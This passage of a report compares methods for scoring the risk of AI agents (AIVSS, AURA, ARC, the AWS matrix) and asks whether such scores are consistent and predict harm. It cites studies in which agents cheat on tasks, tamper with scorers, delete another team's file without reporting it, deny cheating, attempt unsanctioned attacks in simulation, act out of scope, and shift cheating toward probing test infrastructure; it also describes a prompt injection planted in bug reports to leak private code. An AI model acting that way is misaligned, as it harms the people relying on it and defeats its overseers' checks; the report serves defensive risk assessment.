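The weakness is in how companies might apply the rule. OWASP's standard report format has a field for the mitigation factor but no dedicated field for the test that justified it. A reader who sees 6.6 can't tell whether the company tested its safeguards or just believed they worked. The separate entries for "declared" and "tested" boundaries described earlier would help.

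AIVSS also has no rule against counting the same restriction more than once. If a company limits an agent to an approved list of tools, the assessor can lower the Tools score to 0.5, reduce the damage ratings in CVSS, and then count the same list as a mitigation.

The size of the credit is uncertain. OWASP chose 0.67 by consensus because it believes no safeguard can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent. It says the value is provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work.

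#### The repository agent's AIVSS score

Suppose the finding is that a customer can hide an instruction in a bug report, and the assessor gives it a CVSS score of 7.0. Eight of the ten factors get the same score under declared and effective scope. Language, Non-determinism and Self-modification get 1.0, because the agent acts on written reports, varies in what it does, and writes and runs code. Context, Opacity and Persistence get 0.5, while Identity and Multi-agent get 0. The eight scores add up to 4.5.

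The Autonomy and Tools scores depend on whether they are based on the agent's documented or actual permissions. As documented, the agent writes to branches in three repositories and an engineer merges the changes, so each factor gets 0.5. But the agent can actually merge its own changes and run shell commands with a token for thirty repositories, so each factor should get 1.0.

| Assessment | Factor sum | Mitigation factor | AIVSS |
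|---|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | 5.5 | 1.00 | 8.6 |
| Effective scope | 6.5 | 1.00 | 8.9 |
| Declared scope, container credited as strong mitigation | 5.5 | 0.67 | 5.8 |

Overlooking 27 repositories and the ability to merge lowers the score by only 0.3, although a careful assessor would also have raised the CVSS score. Treating the container as a strong safeguard lowers it by a further 2.8 and moves the finding from High to Medium. An assessor with limited time should therefore test the container's boundaries before debating whether to score the agent's tools 0.5 or 1.0.

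### Adding ordinal ratings

The levels of each AIVSS factor are ordered, but nothing establishes that they are equally spaced. Moving an agent from read-only to restricted tools may add very little risk, while moving it from restricted to broad tools may add much more. The levels are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, so both steps raise the factor's score by the same amount.

Suppose agent A has restricted tools and partial logs, and agent B has broad tools and full traceability. In the table below, both agents keep these ratings, and only the number assigned to the middle level changes.

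| Value of the middle level | A's sum | B's sum | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | A |

All three sets of numbers preserve the order of the levels, so the rubric provides no basis for preferring one of them, and the ranking comes from the choice of 0.5.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10, and that nobody should average scores across findings. But its report format also describes the ten factors as ordinal, and the formula still adds them. Using severity bands instead of decimals doesn't solve this, because the sum still determines a finding's band.

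The objection that addition is arbitrary applies only when one agent is worse on some factors and better on others. If one agent is at least as bad as another on every factor and worse on one, its sum will be higher whatever the middle level is worth. Many comparisons of scope and observability are mixed, though, because a company often adds better logs when it gives an agent broader permissions.

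A decision tree can work with the order of the levels alone. OWASP is working on decision trees, based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), to use alongside AIVSS. An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, implements what it calls the AIVSS-SSVC methodology.

#### How one rating hides another

Even with a perfect numerical scale, adding would let a good rating make up for a bad one. An agent with broad tools and full traceability gets 1.0 from Tools and Opacity together, and so does a read-only agent whose actions nobody can trace. The first agent could delete a database, though the company could trace what it did. The second couldn't delete anything, but the company might never learn which secrets it had read. The sum doesn't show whether the company needs to remove permissions, as with the first agent, or improve its logs, as with the second.

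The formula also adds the same amount for broad tools whether or not a human approves every action. This fits poorly with OWASP's description of agent capabilities as a "force multiplier", because none of the ten factors multiplies another. OWASP tells assessors to consider how agents, tools and workflows interact when they reassess a system, but the formula has no term for these interactions.

### AURA's weighted average

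*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a framework that scores an agent's individual actions, either before deployment or while the agent runs. A language model identifies the contexts of an action, such as an untrusted website, and the dimensions of risk, such as consent or privacy. It then rates the action from 0 to 1 for each relevant pair of context and dimension, and a person can correct the ratings.

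The score is called gamma:

γ = Σ u(d) × [Σ p(c|d) × s(c,d)]

Here s(c,d) is the rating for context c on dimension d. The inner sum averages the ratings over contexts, using weights p(c|d) that add up to 1 for each dimension. The outer sum multiplies each dimension's average by its weight, u(d), and adds the results. Dividing by the total weight and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. In a sample set of thresholds, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and sends anything higher to a person.

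In the paper's case study, a web agent is about to submit personal data to create an account. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, but only 0.58 overall. The agent therefore asks the user to confirm an email address and verify their identity before it submits the form. If the decision had depended on consent alone, the action would have gone to a person for review.

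Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem and also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread. Their concentration coefficient is 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the ratings, so it ranges from 0 (even) to 100 (most uneven). The case study's reported variance of 0.07 gives a coefficient of about 53. They recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the variance is high.

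This improves on reporting only an average, but the sample thresholds still use only the average. A company that wants a very bad consent rating to stop an action therefore has to write a separate rule. AURA allows such rules, and one of its examples escalates an action if the legal risk is medium or the overall risk is high.

The weights can hide even more than the averaging does. For example, Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest weighting general dimensions at 50%, industry-specific ones at 40% and action-specific ones at 10%. A danger unique to the action could then get the maximum rating and add only 10 points. If everything else looked harmless, the system would approve the action automatically.

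AURA scores observability through two of its general dimensions, transparency and accountability, so good ratings for them can offset a dangerous permission. It also stores the reasoning behind each assessment, which helps people review AURA's decisions but doesn't show what the agent did outside AURA.

The evidence for AURA is thin. The AURA paper claims that the framework reduces unintended registrations and data leaks in the case study, but gives no measurements and no comparison with an agent that runs without it.

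### ARC's worst rating

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, try to prevent a high risk from disappearing into an average. An assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- Autonomy, decision scope and temporal coupling, which is how far one action sets off others
- Action authority, system reach and blast radius
- Persistence, reversibility and control over other agents
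- Data sensitivity, aggregation risk and the paths by which data can leave

An agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or runs fully autonomously while its user can only monitor it. It goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension goes into Tier 1, although a moderate level of autonomy can raise a borderline case to Tier 2.

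Liu and colleagues include the average to help separate low from medium risk, but it can never change the tier. An average of 1.5 requires a score of 2 or more on at least one dimension, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2.

ARC requires records as a control, with audit logs for Tier 1, enhanced monitoring for Tier 2 and continuous monitoring for Tier 3. None of the twelve dimensions rates an agent's records, so a company can't use good logs to move a powerful agent into a lower tier. But two agents with the same permissions get the same tier even if one has no working log, so someone has to check separately that the required controls exist.

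Illustrative ratings for seven types of agent show how the maximum works. A decision-support system averages only 1.42, but it goes into Tier 3, as Liu and colleagues intended, because it handles regulated data. The ratings also show two weaknesses.

Taking the maximum stops other ratings from cancelling a 3, but it doesn't help when the assessor fails to give a 3 that is warranted. For example, ARC describes transaction agents as carrying out purchases and payments, but rates them 1 for action authority, the level for agents that only read or advise. The rubric reserves 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Correcting this one rating would move transaction agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

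The other weakness is that the tiers separate agents poorly. Four of the seven types go into Tier 3, three into Tier 2 and none into Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a developer types goes into Tier 2, because it remembers the session and sees internal code. Another of the paper's tables lists Tier 1 as the expected tier for such tools. The repository agent would be in Tier 3 because it uses a third-party hosting service. Replacing its token with one limited to three repositories would make it much safer but wouldn't change its tier.

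Liu and colleagues answer the objection that ARC is too restrictive by arguing that early warnings encourage developers to build safeguards, and that low ratings elsewhere shouldn't excuse a serious risk. This is a good argument for displaying the worst rating prominently, but a weaker one for using it alone, because a team with forty agents in Tier 3 still has to decide which to examine first.

ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member. This rule would miss pairs like Parisel's payments and release agents, which each look acceptable but are dangerous together. The ARC paper reports no test of the tiers on deployed agents.

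### The AWS matrix and a multiplied score

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, places agents on a single scale with four levels, which it calls scopes (Huang, 2025, *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*).

| AWS scope | Description |
|---|---|
| 1. No agency | A person starts a fixed, read-only process |
| 2. Prescribed agency | A person approves every action |
| 3. Supervised agency | A person starts the task and the agent then acts alone |
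| 4. Full agency | The agent starts its own tasks, with strategic human oversight |

For each scope, AWS recommends controls in six areas, including audit and logging. Like ARC, its matrix treats observability as a response to risk instead of a rating that can lower it.

Huang, who also leads the AIVSS project, objects that the scale combines an agent's power to read or write with its freedom to act on its own. An agent that monitors data continuously but can't change anything has no obvious place on the scale, because it starts its own work, as in Scope 4, but is read-only, as in Scope 1. Huang also considers "no agency" a misleading name for Scope 1, because an agent that only reads may still choose what to search for and how to combine the results, which is enough to expose private information.

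The criticism fits AWS's scale better than its reasoning. By Huang's own account, AWS distinguishes what an agent may do from how independently it does it. AWS loses that distinction only when it arranges the four scopes along a single scale.

Huang's alternative is a grid of access and autonomy, and the risk score is the product of the two. Read-only access counts as 1, write-only as 2 and both as 3. Low autonomy counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

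| | Low autonomy | Medium autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The grid is clearer than the single scale, but multiplying the axes merges them into one number again. IMDA's two software-engineering agents both score 3, although one is free to read any file and the other needs approval for each change.

The score also contradicts Huang's own discussion of a fraud-detection agent. The agent reads transactions continuously and flags suspicious ones, which gives it a score of 3. An agent that can write but needs approval for each change scores only 2. Yet Huang argues that the fraud-detection agent is inherently less risky, because a person might approve a malicious change. Either Huang's judgement or the formula must be wrong for this case. The formula can't be used to settle which, because it has no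 input for the sensitivity of the data or the quality of the approvals.

Huang illustrates the grid with three agents, including an incident-response agent that gained autonomy over 18 months, but reports no test of whether agents with higher scores have more frequent or more severe incidents.

### Ranking two set-ups of the repository agent

Suppose the company is choosing between two ways of running the repository agent. In the staff set-up, the agent reads only engineers' bug reports and uses libraries the company has reviewed. It can reach all thirty repositories, one of which is public, and merge its own changes. In the public set-up, anyone may submit a bug report, but the agent can reach only three repositories, including the public one, and can't merge. Its log also records the effects of its commands.

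The company rates five parts from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). It also flags any agent that can read strangers' text, read private code and publish to outsiders, a rule based on Parkinson and colleagues' example of leaked private code.

| Part | Staff set-up | Public set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | 1 | 3 |
| Access to private code | 3 | 2 |
| Ways to send data out | 2 | 2 |
| Power to change code | 3 | 2 |
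| Gaps in the records | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **11** | **10** |
| **Maximum** | **3** | **3** |
| **Dangerous combination** | **No** | **Yes** |

The sum makes the staff set-up look riskier, the maximum gives a tie, and the rule flags only the public set-up. The public set-up has the lower sum only because its log is better, and with the staff set-up's log it would also score 11. But that better log wouldn't stop a stranger from planting an instruction that makes the agent copy private code into the public repository.

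The rule isn't always the best guide, because it covers only the attack someone thought to write down, not the agent's own mistakes. If the company is more worried about those mistakes, the staff set-up is worse, since a faulty change could go straight into the main version of any of thirty repositories.

Its advantage is that it points to a specific repair. If the company removes the agent's access to the public repository and blocks its other routes to outsiders, the public set-up no longer has the dangerous combination, even though its sum falls only from 10 to 9 and its maximum stays at 3.

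## Whether the scores are consistent and predict harm

The sum, the maximum and the rule for dangerous combinations produced three different verdicts on the repository agent's two set-ups. To know which verdict to trust, a company needs evidence that independent scorers give the same agent the same rating (reliability), that the rating reflects whatever makes a deployment risky (construct validity), and that agents with higher scores go on to cause more harm (predictive validity).

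A score can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Ten assessors who read the same configuration file may all agree that the repository agent can write to only three repositories, when its token lets it write to thirty.

### Agreement between scorers

The researchers who inspected the code of AutoGen applications agreed fairly well overall but poorly on what the agents could do. There is more research on CVSS, which supplies the starting value for every AIVSS score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024), 196 CVSS users rated common types of software flaw and answered several of CVSS's questions inconsistently. In a follow-up, 68% of the 59 participants gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated.

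This evidence is about ordinary software flaws and an earlier version of CVSS, not about agents. But AIVSS adds ten more judgements, and its own examples show how assessors could disagree about them. In the tool-misuse example, OWASP gives the agent 1.0 for Tools because it can generate and execute code. The Self-modification rubric also assigns 1.0 to an agent that can generate or execute code, but OWASP gives this agent 0.5 because it doesn't run self-modifying code in the scenario. Another assessor could reasonably follow the rubric's wording and give it 1.0.

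That disagreement would only change the score from 9.9 to 10.0. In the goal-manipulation example, an assessor who scored one factor half a point lower would report 6.7 instead of 7.1, which would change the finding from High to Medium.

Disagreement about mitigation affects the score more. Under effective scope, the repository agent scores 8.9 before mitigation. An assessor who considers its container a partial mitigation would report 7.4, and one who considers it a strong mitigation would report 6.0.

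A company can check whether its scores are consistent by having two people independently score the same twenty agents. The sample should include agents near a tier boundary, because almost any two people will agree on how to score clear cases such as a read-only search tool.

#### Language models as scorers

Some methods, including AURA, have a language model assign the ratings. This may make the ratings more consistent, but the model can repeat the same mistake. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky. In one example, an agent frees disk space by deleting files without checking whether they matter. When models read a short summary of each case, they recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. When they read the run itself, the rate fell to between 60.3% and 88.4%, depending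 on the model.

Every run in the test was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often models raise false alarms. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may do better. The gap is still a reason to test an automated scorer on real call records before relying on it, because it may do much better on tidy descriptions.

### Where the AIVSS numbers come from

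A score is calibrated if its numbers match measured quantities, as when it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. AIVSS isn't calibrated yet, because its 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation is still provisional.

The reports that OWASP is waiting for may not support a single number. Tang and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a second copy of the model reviews each proposed action and criticises risky ones. The safeguard cut the share of cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to act safely from 81.7% to 20.4%, a quarter of the original. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share fell only from 95.1% to 54.6%, or 57% of the original. These results suggest that the right credit for a safeguard depends on the model it supervises, though neither fraction can replace 0.67, because an AIVSS score isn't a rate of harm.

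OWASP also asked the project's contributors how the risks rank, and it lists its ten core risks in descending order of expert-assessed severity. Comparing that list with the ten worked scores is a rough check on the formula. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.75 for the AIVSS scores. It is about 0.71 for the CVSS scores alone, so the ten agent factors barely bring the ranking closer to the experts' order. The biggest mismatch is supply-chain risk, which is eighth on the experts' list but tied for third by AIVSS score.

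This comparison uses only one invented scenario per risk, and a different scenario could easily change a score. Even a perfect match would show only that the formula reproduces expert opinion, and the comparison does not test that opinion against actual incidents.

### What permissions leave out

Two agents with identical permissions can carry very different risks if they run on different models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

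Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A more careful agent with the same permissions would have left the file alone, but it would get the same scope score.

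The repository agent's code-inspection ratings and ARC tier, like the tool score, would stay the same if the company replaced one of these models with another. AIVSS has a factor for non-determinism, but it concerns how much an agent's behaviour varies, and an agent that cheated every time would be perfectly predictable.

The tracker's intervals are wide, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's estimated rate is 4.1%, for example, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios aren't a sample of any particular company's work. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. None of these limits could plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

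Models that do well on one test may do badly on another, so a company can't just add one cheating rate to its score. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, but cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Newer models aren't reliably safer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned attack actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The tests ran entirely in simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity turned off, so they measured what the model attempts, not what it would achieve in a product.

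#### Agents that work in teams

The number of agents can matter as much as the model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, for an average of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The second task, building a news recommender, forced a similar choice between limiting misinformation and attracting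 views.

| Model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent, sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12–17 points lower |

On the sepsis task, a gap of 59 points means the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 patients. The same model had the smallest gap on the recommender task, so neither a test of the single agent nor a test of the team on another task would have predicted the result.

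Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours shrank the gap by 84%. These behaviours explained the recommender results less well.

AIVSS has a factor for working with other agents, but it would give all five teams the same value. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder with authority to change any file in the project. If a company used permissions to restrict each coder to its own files, appointing a safety lead would raise that agent's scope score even though it would make the team safer.

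Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one. A hospital that cared more about costs might disagree, though few hospitals would accept missing most of their sepsis patients.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tool for reading teammates' submissions would add only 0.5 to the tool score and nothing to the Tools factor in AIVSS, because it is read-only.

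*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with agents that work for different people. In four simulated settings with shared resources, the group had worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

### The worst case and its likelihood

A defender of scope scores can accept all these results, because the scores are meant to show the worst an agent can do, not how likely it is to do it. An agent that can only read public documents can't delete another team's files, even if its model cheats 62.8% of the time.

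This reply is enough for an agent with a low limit. It helps less with the repository agent, which could put faulty code into thirty repositories whichever model it used. The worst case is equally bad for every model, so it gives the company no reason to prefer one that cheats less.

Small harms also add up. Suppose the worst outcome of a single run is damage that takes an engineer an hour to undo, and every run in which the agent cheats has that outcome. Over 1,000 runs, engineers would spend 8 hours undoing damage at a cheating rate of 0.8% and 628 hours at a rate of 62.8%.

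The reply also fits some scores better than others. A list of effective permissions does describe what could go wrong, but AIVSS also includes likelihood through its threat multiplier, which depends on whether attackers already exploit a flaw. OWASP's reasoning mixes the two as well, describing agents as expanding the "blast radius" of existing flaws but also asking assessors to think in terms of probability. The resulting number is neither a limit on damage nor an estimate of how often damage will occur.

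### What organisations say about their own agents

Many scores start with a questionnaire, so their accuracy depends on how well organisations know their own agents. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than needed, and 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access.

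The 94% were confident about how much access their agents had, not about what the agents would do with it, so the 65% figure doesn't show that this confidence was misplaced. An agent may need permission to delete branches and still delete the wrong one. The 65% also combines 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact with 36% who reported a near miss.

The comparison with how organisations grant access is more troubling. Only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. Even if all of those respondents were confident, at least 61% of the sample were confident without following the practice that would best justify their confidence. Some of them may have removed unneeded access later.

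Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* announced the results. EMA prepared the research for Cequence, which sells security products for AI agents and so benefits from alarming figures. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, reports a similar result, with 53% of organizations experiencing such violations.

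The true share could be higher, because organisations can report only what they notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* adds that 46% of EMA's respondents could not easily produce a complete record of an agent's actions over the previous 30 days. But the 65% is a share of organisations, not of agents, so a company with one near miss among 500 agents counts the same as a company whose only agent caused serious damage.

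EMA's data could still help test whether narrow permissions work, by comparing out-of-scope actions at organisations that grant only the necessary access with those at other organisations. The groups would contain about 66 and 136 organisations, so a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The organisations would also differ in other ways, such as how many agents they run and how closely they watch them.

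Agents are no better a source of answers for the questionnaire. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Recognising a risk also doesn't ensure that an agent will avoid it. The models that Tang and colleagues tested recognised nearly every risk in summary form, but behaved completely safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases when they had to act in the same situations. Each case began just before an earlier agent had done something risky, so these percentages are weak evidence of how safely the models do ordinary work.

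### What a clean test can rule out

A company may prefer to run the agent many times and count violations. If there are none, the test still leaves room for a low rate. With a true rate of p per run, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 runs, p is about 1%. At 10,000 runs a day, that would mean about 100 violations a day.

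| Runs with no violation | Highest rate not ruled out | Violations a day at 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.5% | About 350 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The first row matches the test of PORTICO, which grants and withdraws access as a task proceeds and had no violations in 85 runs. These rates are upper limits, so the true rate may be zero. A company with good evidence that an access check blocks an action doesn't need 30,000 runs to learn that the agent can't take it. The calculation matters most for actions the agent could take but usually doesn't.

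It also assumes the runs are independent. If the 300 runs repeat 30 scenarios ten times each, and an agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the test has only about 30 independent results. It then can't rule out rates up to about 9.5%. Testers can learn more by adding scenarios than by repeating existing ones.

The other assumption is that the checker catches every violation. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. Previous audits of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Missed cases can't explain the whole difference, because the audits covered different models and the 0.3% figure is a share of all logs, not just successful attempts. But NIST, the US standards agency that produced the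 0.3% figure, warned that its transcript review could miss cases and that its counts were detections, not absolute claims about any model.

If a checker catches only one violation in ten, finding none in 300 runs can't rule out a true violation rate of about 10%. Testers can estimate the checker's miss rate by planting known violations among the transcripts. They should plant several kinds, because models may change how they cheat. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and listed prohibited behaviour, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

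### Whether higher scores are followed by more harm

Predictive validity has the weakest support. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their tool score on a simulated inventory, and neither ARC nor Huang's grid includes a test on deployed agents. A team that treats a score of 9 as more dangerous than a score of 6 is therefore relying on the method's reasoning, which may be sound, rather than on a record of successful predictions.

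The history of CVSS shows why the reasoning behind a risk score needs testing. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, found that high CVSS scores were about as good as random choice for picking out the flaws that attackers use. Whether someone had published a demonstration of the attack was a much better guide. CVSS measures severity, so this finding doesn't make its scores wrong, but many teams had also used them to judge how likely an attack was.

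The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) fills that gap for software vulnerabilities. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days, using a statistical model trained on records of past exploitation. After the 30 days, anyone with good exploitation data can check the forecasts. If attackers exploited about 10% of the vulnerabilities with a score of 0.1, the forecasts at that level were well calibrated.

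A similar system for agents would be harder to build. Software vulnerabilities have public identifiers, and the same flaw exists on thousands of machines, so many organisations can report attacks on it. Each agent deployment has its own credentials, tools and instructions, and companies do not routinely pool reports of agent incidents in the same way.

Public reports of misbehaving agents are a starting point for testing whether the scores predict harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 user reports, of which a language model labelled 121 severe and 1,468 negligible. Nobody has verified the events. The collection also leaves out agents that caused no trouble, so it can't show whether agents with broad permissions cause harm more often. For example, if 80% of harmful agents could delete files, that would be little evidence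 that the permission adds risk if 80% of all agents also had it.

#### A study that could validate a score

A proper study would score a large number of agents before they start work and then see which ones cause harm. Two assessors would score each agent independently, once from its declared scope and once from its effective scope. The researchers would also record the model, the kind of work and the number of runs. An agent that runs 10,000 times a day has far more chances to cause harm than one that runs weekly, whatever its permissions.

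Researchers would have to define harm in advance, for example as any unauthorised change or disclosure in the following 90 days that takes more than an hour to repair. Finding these events would be harder. If the researchers relied on each agent's own log, agents with poor records would seem to cause less harm, and poor observability would look like a sign of safety. They would need to audit a random sample of runs from every agent using the same independent records, such as those kept by the operating system and the services the agents contact.

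Another problem is that companies act on the scores. If a high score leads to close supervision, the highest-scoring agents may cause the least harm because the score was useful. The researchers could withhold the scores from teams that supervise low-stakes agents, but doing so would be irresponsible for agents that make payments. For those agents, they could record the supervision each one received and compare agents with similar supervision.

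The study would also have to be large. Suppose 1% of low-scoring agents and 3% of high-scoring agents cause harm within the 90 days. The study would need roughly 770 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few companies have that many comparable agents, so several would have to share data, or a cloud provider would have to run the study across its customers.

With the results, the researchers could randomly pair harmful agents with harmless ones and calculate how often the harmful agent scored higher. If the score had no predictive value, this would happen about half the time. They should also compare the score with simple alternatives, such as the number of runs or whether the agent has any write access. If the number of runs predicts harm just as well, assessors don't need to spend time scoring ten factors and a multiplier.

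Researchers could also test the scores without waiting for incidents. They could score agents from their permissions, attack them in sandboxed copies of their systems, as DamageFlow does, and check whether higher scores go with more damage. They should test the same permissions with several models to show how much of the damage depends on scope and how much on the model. This wouldn't measure how often attacks happen in practice, but if scope scores couldn't predict damage even under attack, they would be hard to defend as a measure of the worst case.

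## How scores are used to approve agents and set their access

Companies have to decide which agents may run even though there is little evidence that scores predict harm. They use assessments in a questionnaire before a review, as a threshold for release, to support a certificate, and as a live signal that changes an agent's access while it works.

### Self-assessment

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* contains seven questions for security staff about an agent. The scope question is whether the agent has its own identity with "well-scoped credentials", and the observability question is whether it keeps a clear record of its actions, inputs and outputs. The other five cover human oversight, the model's built-in safeguards, limits on what tools may do, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). The result is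 a list of safeguards, divided into those in place and those that need consideration, with no numerical score.

The team answers every question itself, and nobody else has to check the answers. Google doesn't collect them. It offers the form for information only, as a way to start conversations.

For the repository agent, the answer to the scope question is no, because it uses an engineer's token. The observability question is harder because the log records each call's arguments but not what the call returned, so engineers might disagree on the answer. A team could also answer yes to all seven questions without testing whether its container can reach the internet. That doesn't matter much when the questions are only used for discussion, but it would if the company treated seven yeses as an approval.

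### Release gates and certificates

A release gate keeps an agent out of service until it meets a condition, which need not involve a score. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) describes a gate based on observability, in which an agent that the company can't monitor isn't allowed to operate in its environment. Under this rule, narrow permissions can't make up for missing records, as they could if permissions and observability were added into one score. Someone still has to decide how much monitoring is enough.

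OWASP's implementation guide for AIVSS uses numerical scores in release decisions. An assessor supplies the ratings and the credit for mitigation, and whoever approves the release compares the resulting score with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 7.0, where the High band begins. The repository agent scores 8.9 on effective scope with no mitigation, but 5.8 on declared scope with its container counted as strong mitigation. Only the second assessment would pass, so the approver should ask for the test that supports the mitigation credit before looking at the score.

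AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, and a crosswalk matches AIVSS with its requirements. An outside auditor examines the company's evidence that it meets the standard. This is a stronger check than self-assessment, but the crosswalk doesn't verify an AIVSS score. An auditor can confirm that a company keeps logs without confirming that its assessor was right to give Opacity 0.5. A buyer would also need to know which model, tools and permissions the agent had at the time of the audit.

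### Scores that change access while an agent runs

Microsoft's identity system, Entra, gives each agent identity a risk level based on its behaviour. The signals Microsoft lists include access to unfamiliar resources, spikes in sign-ins, failed access attempts, sign-ins on behalf of users rated risky, and an administrator's confirmation that the agent has been compromised. A separate component, Conditional Access, can then block risky agents, but only if it has a policy that uses the risk level.

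In October 2026 Microsoft extended this approach through Project Perception, its system of automated security agents. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the system combines signals from identity, data, cloud, endpoint, network and runtime systems to calculate the risk of what an agent is attempting at the time. "Guardian Agents" supervise the agent and intervene as the risk rises. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (2026), a company could let an agent read data but not change it, require a person's approval for a consequential action, or stop the agent. People set the policies and approval boundaries.

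The inputs come mostly from sensors, so a team can't lower the score by rewording an answer. Security staff can review the record to see why the risk rose. Lagonsin gives no figures on how often the calculation is right.

The Entra signals may have two weaknesses, although this is inferred and not a test result. If the repository agent has written to all thirty repositories since its first week, none of them will count as unfamiliar. Failed access attempts could also make a well-restricted agent look worse than an over-permissioned one, because an agent with a token for three repositories produces a signal when it tries to write to a fourth and fails, while the same attempt succeeds with the engineer's token. A behavioural score therefore works best alongside a calculation of effective scope.

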